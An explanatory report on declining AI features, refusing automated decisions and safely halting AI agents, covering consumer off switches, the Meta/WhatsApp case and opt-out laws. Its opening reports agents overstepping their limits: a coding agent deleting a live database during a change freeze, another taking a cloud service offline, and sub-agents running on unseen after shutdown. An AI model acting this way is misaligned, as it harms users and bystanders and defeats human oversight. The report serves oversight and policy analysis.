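# Opting out of AI and safely shutting down AI systems that hold delegated tasks

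## What it means to decline, switch off or shut down an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work for which people would ordinarily need judgement, such as summarising documents, recognising faces, ranking job applicants and planning routes. For most of their history, these systems produced an output and a person decided what to do with it, but a growing number now act on their own output. These newer systems, called AI agents, carry out tasks by taking actions in other systems, such as paying, booking, writing records or sending messages. A delegated task is work that a person or organisation has authorised an AI system to do on their behalf, and that other people may be counting on. An AI agent usually has a supplier, which develops or hosts its model, and a deployer, which uses the agent in its own operations or offers it to customers.

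A user can end a chatbot conversation by closing the window, but an agent with delegated tasks can do damage before the people affected know to stop it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 incidents from two public archives of AI failures, and they begin with three that show the difference. In February 2023, a journalist spent two hours trying to steer Microsoft's Bing chatbot away from declarations of love, and he could have closed the window. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's live database during a freeze on changes, and the founder learned of it afterwards. The same year, Amazon's Kiro agent, which was assigned to fix a bug and had an engineer's access rights, took a cloud service offline in mainland China for roughly thirteen hours. The people who lost the service had never dealt with the agent. Wang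 and colleagues attribute the difference to how much an agent does between the points at which a person steps in, rather than to the model's ability. Because the archives rely on press coverage, the collection is useful for identifying kinds of failure but not for estimating how common each kind is.

### Five acts that share a vocabulary

People use "opt out", "switch off" and "shut down" almost interchangeably, and they often argue about one act using examples of another. Five acts deserve separate names because a different party performs each one and different people bear the burden.

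| Act | Who performs it | Who mainly bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Declining an AI feature | The user of a product | The user, who loses a convenience |
| Refusing an automated decision | The person whom the decision concerns | The organisation, which must find someone to decide; sometimes the person, through delay |
| Telling one's own agent to stop | The user who gave it the task | The user, and anyone with whom the agent had already dealt |
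| Halting a system in operation | The deployer | The deployer, and the customers, patients or partners who relied on the system |
| Halting a model | The supplier or a government | Every deployer that built on the model, and the people they serve |

*How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, starts with a small case, the AI features that software updates keep adding. Some people adopt them at once, and others find them annoying or in the way. Some products have an off switch that stops a feature from running instead of only hiding it. Opting out of training is a separate choice, since someone who likes a feature may still object to the company training its models on their work.

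A person who refuses an automated decision is refusing a system that someone else chose, such as a benefits office or an employer, and so cannot simply close it. The person wants the decision made another way, normally by a human being. In October 2022 the White House's *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback*, now an archived document, gave the example of an unemployment benefits system in Colorado that required applicants to prove their identity with a smartphone. No human alternative was readily available, and many people lost access to benefits. An opt-out right is a legal right to refuse a given use of AI, such as a decision made by a machine alone. Legislatures can also provide for human involvement without granting a right to refuse. According to the law firm newsletter Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026), California has enacted a requirement of human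 involvement when employers use automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, and Delaware's new provisions on employment decisions, in force from January 2027, include requests for human review.

At common law, a principal, the person an agent acts for, ends the relationship by withdrawing the agent's authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure around AI agents, applies the same rule to stopping a software agent. The withdrawal can be partial. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (December 2023) distinguishes halting one category of actions, for instance by cutting off access to financial credentials, from shutting the agent down entirely.

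When a deployer halts an AI system, the consequences fall mostly on people who did not order the halt. A guide to AI "kill switches" from the trade publisher TechTarget includes the case of a support agent that issues refunds outside company policy. The company can disable the agent immediately, but customers halfway through legitimate claims have no say in that decision. Deployers are in the same position when a supplier or government halts a whole model, since someone else decides when their system stops, even if it was working perfectly.

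### What a system holds along with a delegated task

An example in OpenAI's paper shows why stopping an agent partway through a task is awkward. An agent is arranging a meeting of five people, and somebody terminates it after it has sent two invitations. Stopping the program does not by itself deal with four things the agent may hold at that moment. The first is authority, meaning the credentials and permissions that let it use the calendar and the email account. The second is state, meaning its information about the work, here that two invitations have gone out and three have not. The third is commitments to others, since two people are now keeping an hour free. The fourth is an in-flight action, one that the agent has already sent to another system and whose outcome is not yet final, as would be the case if a third invitation were waiting in the mail server's queue.

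An AI agent's authority can outlast the agent because it spreads to other systems. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, list where it can remain: credentials passed to other programs, queued jobs, timers, reservations and operations already under way at another company. In one case they construct, an operator is correctly told that a task is cancelled, revokes the agent's credential and sees the program exit. But a remote queue has already accepted a message from the agent, and another program can still use that message to turn a reservation into a completed transaction. In their tests, three runs that relied only on cancelling the task or withdrawing authority at the source let an action of this kind through. Runs in which the receiving system also checked for withdrawn authority blocked it. The tests involved no real outside companies, so they show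 how the problem can arise but not how often it does.

Shutting down an agent may not stop the agents it has delegated work to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a supervising agent that an operator terminates while the sub-agents it launched keep running, out of sight. A shutdown can also set off a new task. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) considers a task that begins when a regular signal from the agent stops, so the operator has to disable that task before shutting the agent down. Ending a session also differs from removing an agent permanently. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that a revoked agent may still have its registration and its trusted connections to other systems. Proper off-boarding has to delete those and hand over or retire whatever the agent was in charge of.

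Other people often notice an agent's state and commitments first, but this literature covers them less than it covers credentials. If the only reliable list of finished and unfinished work is in the agent's memory, stopping the agent carelessly can destroy the list and leave the work half done.

If a user turns off the summaries that an email program shows above long messages, the user just reads the messages, because the feature has no commitments to others and no tasks under way. An agent that schedules a hospital's patient transport, by contrast, might hold a login to the ambulance company's booking system, the current list of who is waiting where, the next day's bookings for dialysis patients, and a request, not yet confirmed by the dispatcher, to divert a vehicle. If someone stops the agent at six in the morning and nobody is ready to take over, a patient may miss treatment. That patient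 did not choose the AI system, may not know it exists, and had no part in the decision to stop it.

### Hard stop, drain, fallback and safe state

A halt is any interruption of a running AI system, temporary or permanent. The hospital in the example could halt its agent in very different ways.

A hard stop ends all activity immediately, even if work is unfinished. According to TechTarget, it cuts the agent's network connections, terminates the software it runs in and revokes its keys. It is disruptive by design, and TechTarget reserves it for faults where stopping the damage matters more than avoiding disruption.

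Draining an AI system means giving it no new work and letting tasks already begun reach a safe end point. *Decommissioning AI Agents*, a blog post by the software vendor Kovrr, puts draining before the withdrawal of credentials because the reverse order leaves unfinished work, such as partial transactions and half-written records, "in a state nobody owns". A vendor's blog is weak authority, but the reasoning is easy to check, since an agent that has lost its login cannot finish or cancel a booking. If the fault lies in the work itself, however, as when an agent is paying the wrong people, letting it finish makes matters worse.

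A fallback does the work while the AI system is halted. It may consist of people, simpler software or another model. The White House document gives the simple example of a building manager who can open the door when the card reader fails. It called for an immediately available fallback for time-critical systems, including those that form a critical part of health care.

A safe state is a condition in which a halted system causes no further harm to people, property or records. Under the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a "high-risk" system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state". The article does not define the phrase, and what counts as safe depends on the system. TechTarget likens the AI kill switch to the red emergency button on a factory floor. The comparison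 suits a press, which hurts nobody once it stops, but not the transport agent, because patients can come to harm when it does nothing. Its safe state therefore has to include a dispatcher who has the list.

### Two positions on stopping

One position is that people should always be able to refuse AI or stop it. The argument is partly about consent and partly that systems fail in ways their makers did not foresee. The White House document argued that no amount of testing removes such failures. It cites a patient who went without pain medication because hospital software had confused her medication history with her dog's. Even after she found the explanation, her doctors were afraid to override the system. For agents, the argument is also about control. OpenAI proposed that deployers could be required to ensure that a user can start a graceful shutdown at any time, and that an agent should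 be unable to block it. Article 14 likewise provides for overseers who can decide, in any particular situation, not to use a high-risk system.

The other position is that halting an agent is itself risky and needs preparation and somebody's approval. The best example, from the same OpenAI paper, is an agent that is malfunctioning but still helping in a life-threatening emergency. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt's observation that terminating an agent may be costly or impractical where it would cause significant economic loss. The proposal would narrow what the agent may do instead of revoking everything, under notice periods that the parties agree on before any trouble starts.

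If every shutdown needs approval, a harmful system keeps running by default, and the operator who profits from it is usually the one who calls it too important to stop. But a right to stop a system at will lets one person put other people's safety at risk.

Much of the disagreement between supporters of a right to refuse AI and supporters of prepared, approved shutdowns fades once declining, switching off and shutting down are treated as separate acts. The case for refusal is strongest where the person who refuses bears most of the consequences, as with an unwanted feature, or where an organisation can supply a human decision-maker. Even there, the White House included the words "where appropriate" in its principle. The case for preparation and approval applies to deployers, suppliers and governments, whose shutdowns affect other people, and not to someone turning off an email summary. The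 two positions also share some requirements. The clerk who handles cases for people who refuse the automated system is often the person who could take over if that system went down, so an organisation that has dismissed all such clerks can satisfy neither side.

They conflict in three places. One is the personal agent that has made commitments. The user has the right to stop it, but the two people it invited to a meeting are still keeping an hour free. OpenAI proposes preparing a fallback procedure in advance, such as a script that tells the invitees the agent has terminated. That works for a meeting, but OpenAI conceded that for complicated tasks the fallback might itself need to be an agent.

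Zhu and Wang consider a shared system in which a remote worker program serves two independent clients. If one client withdraws, shutting down the worker would cut off the other client's valid work, but leaving it running might let the first client's cancelled task continue under the second client's permission. The system must therefore let each client stop its own work without stopping the other's, which is hard to build.

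A deployer faces the hardest conflict when a system is causing harm while providing a needed service. TechTarget warns that a delay of even a few seconds can let a malfunctioning agent do serious damage. Preparation done in advance adds no delay at that point, so people on either side of the conflict can agree on it. Approval does take time, and someone must decide beforehand whether the system stops or keeps running if the approver cannot be reached.

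## Giving people an off switch for AI features in consumer products

Whether people can refuse an unwanted AI feature in a phone or email program depends on the settings the maker has built, which vary a good deal, even between products of the same company.

### What the makers allow in late 2026

Apple Intelligence is Apple's tools for rewriting text, summarising notifications and generating images. One switch in the settings turns it off on that device, which then deletes its stored AI models, according to UW–Madison's *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence* (2026), a university support page. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, still handles basic requests, according to Quick Online Tips' *How to Turn Off AI Features Everywhere*, a consumer guide based on makers' help pages where they exist. iDownloadBlog's *How to turn off all Apple Intelligence features on iPhone* says the switch turns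 off "nearly all" of the features, so a few may keep running. Apple also lets people block the writing tools, image creation and ChatGPT separately through Screen Time, the iPhone's parental controls.

Apple has no single setting that allows AI to run on the phone but stops it from sending data to a remote server. A product manager confirmed this in *Apple Intelligence Management*, a discussion on Apple's developer site, and suggested turning off the individual features that may use outside servers. Samsung offers such a setting for Galaxy AI, its equivalent set of tools. Each feature has its own switch, and "Process data only on device" disables all those that need a remote server.

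Gmail has three separate settings for what Google calls smart features:

- One covers Gmail, Chat and Meet, and controls conveniences such as suggested replies.
- Another covers Google Workspace, the wider family of office programs, and includes asking Gemini, Google's AI assistant, to summarise or draft.
- The last one lets other Google products, such as Maps and Wallet, use the person's mail and files.

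All of them are off by default for people in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Japan. Elsewhere, they are on by default, according to Google's guide for administrators. Brinkmann (2025), in *Gemini in Gmail may have been enabled by default*, reports that one of his accounts had them on despite the European default.

Quick Online Tips reports that the options for turning off AI vary across Google's other products. The owner of an Android phone can go back to the older Google Assistant, choose a different assistant or choose none. Deleting the Gemini app does not change the phone's default assistant, so the owner has to change that separately. In the Chrome browser, people can hide Gemini, but Google describes no full off switch for personal accounts. AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above Google's search results, have no off setting. Searchers can instead pick the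 Web filter, which shows only links, and make it the browser's default.

In the desktop versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint, anyone with a personal account can turn off Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, by clearing a checkbox named "Enable Copilot". Microsoft warns that removing the Copilot icon does not turn the assistant off, because other menus still lead to it. The web and phone versions lack the checkbox, and Microsoft points their users to a broader privacy setting. On Windows 11, people can uninstall the separate Copilot app like any other program.

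WhatsApp users have the least control. They cannot deactivate Meta AI, the app's built-in assistant, as heise online's *WhatsApp function enables AI deactivation in chats* reports. They can mute it and turn on Advanced Chat Privacy, which stops anyone in a particular chat from calling up the assistant. The setting is off by default, and EFF notes that users must turn it on separately for each chat.

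Mozilla added a page of AI controls to the desktop settings of its Firefox browser in version 148, released in February 2026. Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* lists five features that people can manage separately: translation, descriptions of images in PDF files, suggested groups of tabs, previews of links and a chatbot in the sidebar. A single switch, "Block AI enhancements", covers all of them.

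| What the user can get | Products |
|---|---|
| Off | Apple Intelligence (nearly all of it); Galaxy AI, one feature at a time; Gemini in Gmail; Gemini as the Android assistant; Copilot in desktop Word, Excel and PowerPoint; the Copilot app in Windows 11; AI features in desktop Firefox |
| Hidden | Gemini in Chrome; Copilot in Office, if the user only removes the icon; AI Overviews, if the searcher uses the Web filter |
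| No control of its own | AI Overviews as a lasting setting in Google Search; Meta AI in WhatsApp; Copilot in the web and phone versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint |

### How Microsoft scaled back Copilot

In 2026 Microsoft announced that it would remove Copilot from the Windows programs Photos, Notepad, the Snipping Tool and Widgets. According to Mozilla's *Old habits die hard*, a Copilot app had earlier installed itself without asking on computers that ran Microsoft's office programs, new laptops had a key that opened Copilot, and Windows 11 put its icon on the taskbar by default. Microsoft had also planned to build the assistant into the notification centre, the Settings app and File Explorer. Mozilla attributes the retreat to user backlash. It competes with Microsoft in browsers, so its account of Microsoft's motives deserves caution, though Windows users could check for the taskbar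 icon themselves.

When Microsoft took Copilot out of Notepad, it made the choice for all users, including any who liked the feature, instead of giving them an off switch. It could put Copilot back in the same way.

Microsoft added a control for turning off AI in Teams, its program for online meetings. Endicott (2026), in *Teams now lets organizers easily shut down Copilot, Facilitator, and Recap*, reported in July 2026 that simpler settings let a licensed organiser turn off Copilot, the note-taking Facilitator and Intelligent Recap, which summarises the meeting afterwards. Moore (2026), in *Microsoft makes major Teams AI U-turn following user revolt*, also attributes the change to a backlash. Only the organiser has this control, so a guest who objects to AI notes of what they say must persuade the organiser or leave the call.

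Some people want such controls, but it is much harder to establish how many. Mozilla writes that it has heard from many people who want nothing to do with AI and from others who want useful AI tools. It cites no survey and gives no numbers for either group. Complaints can't show how many people want the controls, because those who complain may not be representative of all users, and a company may back down in response to a small but vocal group.

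### The competition case over Meta AI in WhatsApp

When Meta AI appeared in WhatsApp, Meta called it "entirely optional", although users could not remove its button from the screen, as DailyAI's *WhatsApp users angry over “optional” Meta AI that can’t be turned off* (2025) reported. The feature was optional in the sense that nobody had to tap the button.

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, was more concerned and opened an investigation in July 2025. It alleged a breach of Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which forbids companies to abuse a dominant position. According to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority launches investigation into Meta* (2025), Meta dominated consumer messaging and had added its assistant to WhatsApp without users asking for it, placing it prominently on the screen and in the search bar. This could let Meta steer its messaging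 customers into a new market without having to offer a better assistant. The authority also feared that people would become dependent on Meta AI, since its answers seemed to become more useful as they gave it more information.

The case then expanded beyond what users saw to include rivals' access to WhatsApp. In October 2025, Meta introduced new terms for businesses on the app that shut out other companies' AI chatbots. AGCM widened its investigation in November (AGCM, *The Italian Competition Authority opens procedure for the adoption of interim measures*, 2025). In December, AGCM (2025) announced interim measures against Meta over the terms. Interim measures are temporary orders that apply while a case continues.

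Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, closed its case on 8 June 2026 without clearing Meta. The European Commission had extended its own investigation to Italy in April, and under EU rules the AGCM could then no longer apply EU competition law to the same conduct, as Teleborsa's *AGCM chiude istruttoria su Meta AI* (2026) explains. The next day the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival chatbots' access to WhatsApp. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that the order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation and that Meta said it would appeal. Meta complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a service that many European businesses pay for.

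The Commission has since published its full decision. It rejected Meta's claims that technical pressures justified the exclusion and that charging rivals a fee had restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The investigation continues.

The order helps WhatsApp users who prefer ChatGPT to Meta AI, but not those who want no assistant, because it covers rivals' access to the app and not the Meta AI button. The AGCM never ruled on its original allegation about pre-installing the assistant. Competition law is therefore an indirect route to an off switch, and so far it has not led to one in WhatsApp.

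### Should every AI feature have an off switch?

Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, Mozilla's chief executive, has said that AI should always be "something people can easily turn off", as quoted in The Hacker News' *Disable Generative AI Features* (2026). The simplest argument for an off switch is consent, because people chose their email service or browser before its maker added AI features. Michigan Public's *Want to opt out of AI?* (2025), a radio report from NPR, describes Kara Quinn, a homeschool teacher who was changing her email address because her provider had begun to summarise her messages. She asked who had decided that she would not get to read what another human being wrote. She can still leave, but a new address means telling every friend, bank and school about it.

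The privacy argument is more specific, because software has to read a message to summarise it. In November 2025 a user claimed on social media that Gmail had automatically opted people in to AI training on their private mail, which Google denied, as TechSpot reported. According to Google's help page, however, Google may use a person's data to improve smart features while those features are on. The privacy argument is weaker when the AI runs on the user's own device. Firefox's panel is helpful here because it labels which features send data elsewhere, according to Privacy Guides' *Firefox 148 Releases with Promised AI Killswitch Feature* (2026).

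EFF holds that people should always be able to opt out of training, but says only that it would "really be nice" to get rid of AI features altogether. Putting training first makes sense because people can ignore an unwanted button, while their data can be used without their seeing it.

An individual off switch does not solve every privacy problem, however. If a friend asks Meta AI a question in a shared WhatsApp chat, that part of the conversation loses the end-to-end encryption that keeps anyone but the participants from reading it. This happens even if the other person has turned off every AI setting on their own phone, so only a control on the chat itself would help.

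Two further arguments concern market power and error. A company that already has the users can put its own assistant in front of them, and people who never open the settings keep whatever the company chose. An off switch alone does little about that, so the competition argument supports asking people first more strongly than it supports a switch they can find later. The argument from error supports a switch more directly. Someone who reads a bad summary often cannot tell it is bad without opening the original, and by then the summary has saved them no time. People who have been misled a few times have good reason to want the originals back.

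A chatbot or dedicated translation app doesn't need a separate off switch for AI, because it would be useless without it and users can simply close or delete the app. That reasoning doesn't apply to WhatsApp and Word, which people used for years before either had an assistant. Search is a mixed case. Google relies on machine learning to rank its results, so turning that off would leave very little of the search engine. Its AI summaries are easier to turn off, because the Web filter already shows results without them. Google could make that filter a lasting setting without building a new product.

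**Some AI features protect people other than the user.** Meta uses AI tools, among other measures, to find ads in which criminals impersonate celebrities, and it reported removing 159 million scam ads in a year. The Associated Press's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* also reports the European Commission's preliminary finding that Meta does too little. If accounts could opt out of this detection, scammers would do so. Emergency braking in cars raises the same problem, since a driver who turns it off may hit someone in front of the car.

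This is the strongest reply, but it covers fewer features than makers might like. Whether it applies depends on who gets hurt when the feature is off. A spam filter mostly protects the person who receives the mail, so letting that person turn it off does little harm to anyone else, though letting senders opt out would defeat its purpose. An email summary protects nobody, so the reply doesn't apply to it. Even where the reply succeeds, someone whose account a fraud detector wrongly closes needs a person to review the decision, which is a separate right from switching off a feature.

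A company that offers a version of its product without AI has to test and support that version too. This costs little when the AI features sit on top of an older product, because the older product is still there. It costs more when AI has replaced a component. Android users, for example, can return to Google Assistant only as long as Google keeps running it, and a company should not have to maintain an old assistant forever because some customers dislike the new one. But a company can let people turn off a feature without restoring its predecessor. Android lets users choose to have no assistant at all, which gives them a way to refuse the new one and costs Google very little.

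This reply is stronger for small businesses than for software companies. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank with industry support, gave NPR the example of an electrician who uses AI to tell customers when he is free. Castro was objecting to rules that would make the electrician disclose the AI, but an off switch would burden him more than disclosure, because he would have to answer the messages himself while working.

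The case for an off switch is good for the many ordinary AI features, such as summaries, writing aids, image tools and assistants, added to products that already worked without them. The objections mostly concern other kinds of AI, and the maker only has to add a setting. An assistant that also carries out tasks, such as booking a table, needs more than a switch because turning it off may leave a booking half made.

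### A test for a real off switch

Many settings that look like off switches do less than people expect. People should be able to find the switch without instructions, and it should stop the AI from processing their data as well as from appearing on the screen. It should also keep the AI off after updates, leave unrelated features working, and cover everyone who uses a shared device.

Firefox is a good example of how an off switch should handle updates. Mozilla promises that people's choices will stay in place when the browser updates, and the single switch also blocks AI features that Mozilla has yet to add. If it covered only current features, people would have to reset it with each new release. The table applies the test to Gmail and to Copilot in Word.

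| Requirement | Gmail | Copilot in Word, personal account |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | Partly: the settings sit in two places | Partly: one checkbox, but each program and each computer has its own |
| Stops processing | Yes from then on, though Google may keep what it has already learned | Yes on the desktop; removing the icon does not |
| Survives updates | Google's help page gives no assurance | Microsoft's help page gives no assurance |
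| Costs no unrelated function | No | Yes with the checkbox; no with the broader privacy setting |
| Covers a shared device | No: the setting belongs to the account | Yes: it applies to everyone on that computer |

Gmail's main failing is that it bundles old and new functions. Turning off the setting for Gmail, Chat and Meet removes suggested text, quick replies, the cards that track parcels and trips, and the sorting of mail into Primary, Social and Promotions. Brinkmann also lists reminders to reply, spelling correction and grammar correction. Most Gmail users would not think of inbox tabs as AI, and Brinkmann says Google added Gemini to the bundle in 2025. TechSpot also lists spam filters, probably by misreading Google's list, which mentions filtering only in the sense of sorting mail into categories.

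Someone who objects only to Gemini's summaries and drafts can turn off just the Workspace setting and keep the inbox tabs and suggested replies. However, this also stops Google from adding flights from Gmail to the calendar and personalising search in Drive. Google could separate these functions, since it already gives some other smart features their own switches.

Finding the settings also takes some persistence. The University of Michigan's *Turn Off Smart Features* has people clear a box, reload the page, return to the settings, open a second menu and turn off two more switches. Google applies changes to every device where the person is signed in, but warns that some changes made on a computer do not show up in the mobile app. People who read mail mostly on a phone may need to check the settings there too.

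Turning the settings off stops Google from using the person's mail for these features or to improve them. Google may keep what it has already learned from the mail, and no switch could easily undo that. This is a reason to prefer the European default, where the features are off until the person turns them on.

Users lose less with Copilot's checkbox, because it removes Copilot and leaves the rest of Word alone. The broader privacy setting also removes text predictions, PowerPoint's design suggestions and automatic image descriptions. Blind people who use screen readers depend on such descriptions, so a household that uses this setting may lose something important to one of its members. Microsoft offers the setting for versions that lack the checkbox, and people who used it before the checkbox existed can now change it back and recover those functions.

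The Word checkbox applies to one computer, so a parent who clears it on a shared machine turns Copilot off for the whole family, including a student who wanted it, but has to clear it again on a second laptop. Gmail's settings apply to one account on every device and don't affect other people who sign in on the same machine. Microsoft also uses account-based settings in Outlook, its own email program. A school that wants no AI on its laptops needs a device setting, while an adult who wants no AI on any device needs an account setting.

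## Handling a request to opt out of an automated decision

Someone who wants a human to decide on their loan or tenancy needs a legal right to that, because the lender or landlord controls the system's settings. The law gives fewer such rights than people tend to assume. According to FTI Consulting's *Adapting Privacy Rights Processes for Emerging AI Regulations* (2026), the EU's AI Act contains no opt-out right of its own. US state privacy laws generally give people no broad right to keep their data out of AI training, according to Jessani's *AI and consumer rights*. The law does regulate decisions with serious consequences, but mostly only those that software makes with little or no human involvement.

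| Law | Applies from | Decisions that count | What the person gets | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Protection from the decision; where an exception applies, usually human review and a chance to contest | Contract, legal authorisation, explicit consent |
| UK: Articles 22A–22D | 5 February 2026 | The same | Information, human review and a chance to contest, but no opt-out | Stricter rules for sensitive data; looser ones for police |
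| California: privacy regulations | 1 January 2027 | No real human involvement; finance, housing, education, work, health care | An opt-out, or an appeal to a person | An appeal offered instead; some hiring, admission, work and pay decisions |
| Colorado: Automated Decision-Making Technology Act | 1 January 2027 | Software materially influences the outcome in one of seven areas | Correction of data and human review, but no opt-out | Fraud prevention, security; review only if "commercially reasonable" |
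| Other state privacy laws | Various dates, many since 2023 | Usually solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | An opt-out from profiling | Usually fraud prevention and security |

### What each law gives

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. This would normally cover a refused loan but not a film recommendation. The article works as a ban with exceptions, so people do not have to ask for its protection. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human step in, give their view and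 contest the decision.

Many organisations buy scores from another company and then make the final decision themselves. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when it accepts or refuses a customer.

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. The proposal would let an organisation call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The Council and the European Parliament must both agree to the change, and member states in the Council have resisted it. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that the Council's draft compromise appeared to drop the changes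 to Article 22, which EDRi welcomed. Barczentewicz, who wanted a bolder reform, complained in June that the Council was trimming the package (*EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026). Since critics on opposite sides agree that the Council is scaling back the package, a weaker Article 22 looks less likely than it did in November, but the negotiations could still change that. The EU amended the AI Act separately, so the new deadlines there do not affect Article 22.

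The UK had nearly the same article until February 2026, when the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* reports that the UK regulator describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British landlord can now let software alone refuse a tenant without needing an exception. The landlord must tell the tenant about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide a person to intervene, but the tenant cannot insist beforehand that a person decide.

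Stricter UK rules remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. A significant decision based on such data can be fully automated only if the person explicitly consents, or if the decision has a contractual or legal basis and also serves a substantial public interest. Police may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, so companies may have to revise procedures they write now.

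California has one of the most detailed opt-out rights. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but companies have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), issued by the state's privacy agency, define human involvement as review by someone who knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A company therefore cannot avoid the rules by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The rules do not apply to government bodies or many non-profits.

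According to CompliancePoint's *CCPA ADMT, Cybersecurity Audit, and Risk Assessment Rules Finalized*, a Californian company does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. CompliancePoint also lists exceptions for hiring, admission, work allocation and pay. MS Law Group adds that in these cases the software must be used only for that purpose and must not discriminate unlawfully. Fraud prevention and security are not among the exceptions. A company may refuse a request that it reasonably believes to be fraudulent, but it must explain why.

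Many companies will probably prefer offering an appeal to offering an opt-out, because people the software accepts have no reason to appeal. Appeals also have some advantages for applicants, who can take a quick approval and ask for a person only if the software refuses them. But the person reviewing an appeal may hesitate to contradict the software's refusal. An opt-out avoids this problem because the person decides without seeing a decision from the software.

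Older guides to Colorado's law are unreliable because the law has changed so much. In May 2024 the state passed a broad AI Act that required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It postponed the start from February to June 2026, then replaced the act before it took effect. The governor signed the new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, though ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies. MS Law Group's guide still describes the 2024 act, which required companies to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision. The new law instead requires a plain-language description of the decision and of the software's part in it.

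The new act covers education, employment, housing, lending and other financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services. It applies whenever software materially influences a decision, even if a person makes the final choice, which makes it broader than California's rules in this respect. It does not cover fraud prevention, cybersecurity or controls against money laundering, and it has separate arrangements for many health-care providers and insurers. People who get a bad result can have wrong data corrected and can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act does not define that phrase, but the attorney general must issue rules on these rights by 1 January 2027, and they may clarify it.

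Colorado's general privacy law, in force since July 2023, lets people opt out of profiling, the automated evaluation of a person, when it feeds into a significant decision. A company may decline the request if a person with authority to change the result has independently reviewed the data or the software's output. Connecticut, Texas and several other states have similar rights, but the usual wording covers only "solely automated decisions", according to WashU Law's *Data Privacy & Consumer Protection*. In those states, the opt-out usually doesn't apply if the company involves a person in the decision. Minnesota and Connecticut also let people question a result, learn what might have changed it, and get a new evaluation if the data was wrong.

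### A refused rental application

Suppose a woman in Denver applies online for a flat in March 2027. The landlord is a company with thousands of flats. Its software scores applicants on their credit file, income and court records, and refuses anyone below a cut-off without an employee reviewing the case. The software has matched her to the eviction record of someone else with the same name.

The landlord's first duty is to give notice before the software influences the decision. Colorado accepts a prominent public notice near the transaction, such as a link beside the application form. The best place is directly above the submit button, because that is the applicant's last chance to choose. If the landlord also lets flats in California, it can write one notice for both states. California's notice must name the alternative, such as a purely human review, and promise not to retaliate, according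 to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*. If the applicant opts out at this point, an employee should assess her application without the score.

In this case she does not opt out, and the software rejects her. The landlord then has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in it, and to explain how she can find out which data it used and where the data came from. The landlord must also tell her how to correct errors and ask for a human review.

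She now makes her request. FTI Consulting recommends a single form that asks people whether they want to opt out, get information, correct data or have a person reconsider. This helps because people rarely know the legal name for what they want. If she ticks "opt out" after the refusal, an employee who takes this literally will stop the software from processing her data and leave the refusal in place. California's rule has the same gap. It gives companies 15 business days to stop processing that has already begun, but stopping does not by itself reverse a decision. The landlord should treat a late opt-out as a request for a new decision by a person.

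The identity check should depend on what she asks for. An impostor would gain very little by requesting a human review in her name, so matching the application number and email address is enough. According to MS Law Group, some state laws also limit identity checks on opt-out requests to keep opting out easy. A request to see her credit data needs a stricter check, because sending the file to an impostor would harm her. Asking for a passport scan for both requests would be simpler for the landlord but would put off people with legitimate requests.

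The landlord then gives the case to an employee who can approve the application. Colorado requires the reviewer to be trained, to consider the available relevant primary evidence, and to avoid defaulting to the software's output. Here the primary evidence is the court record, her payslips and a reference from her last landlord. The reviewer opens the court record, sees a different date of birth and removes the eviction from her file. The act requires companies to correct the facts behind scores and predictions, but not the scores or predictions themselves, so the reviewer must also set the old score aside. Colorado expects reviewers to understand what went into the score, so they cannot always ignore it. They can still read the evidence before looking at the score, which makes them less likely to simply agree with it.

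The reply should give her the new decision, the reasons for it, and what the software and the reviewer each contributed. It should also arrive while the flat is still available. Colorado's act gives the landlord 30 days to explain a refusal but sets no deadline for the review itself, and a flat in a busy city may go to another tenant within days. A landlord who takes the right seriously would hold the flat briefly or offer her the next comparable one.

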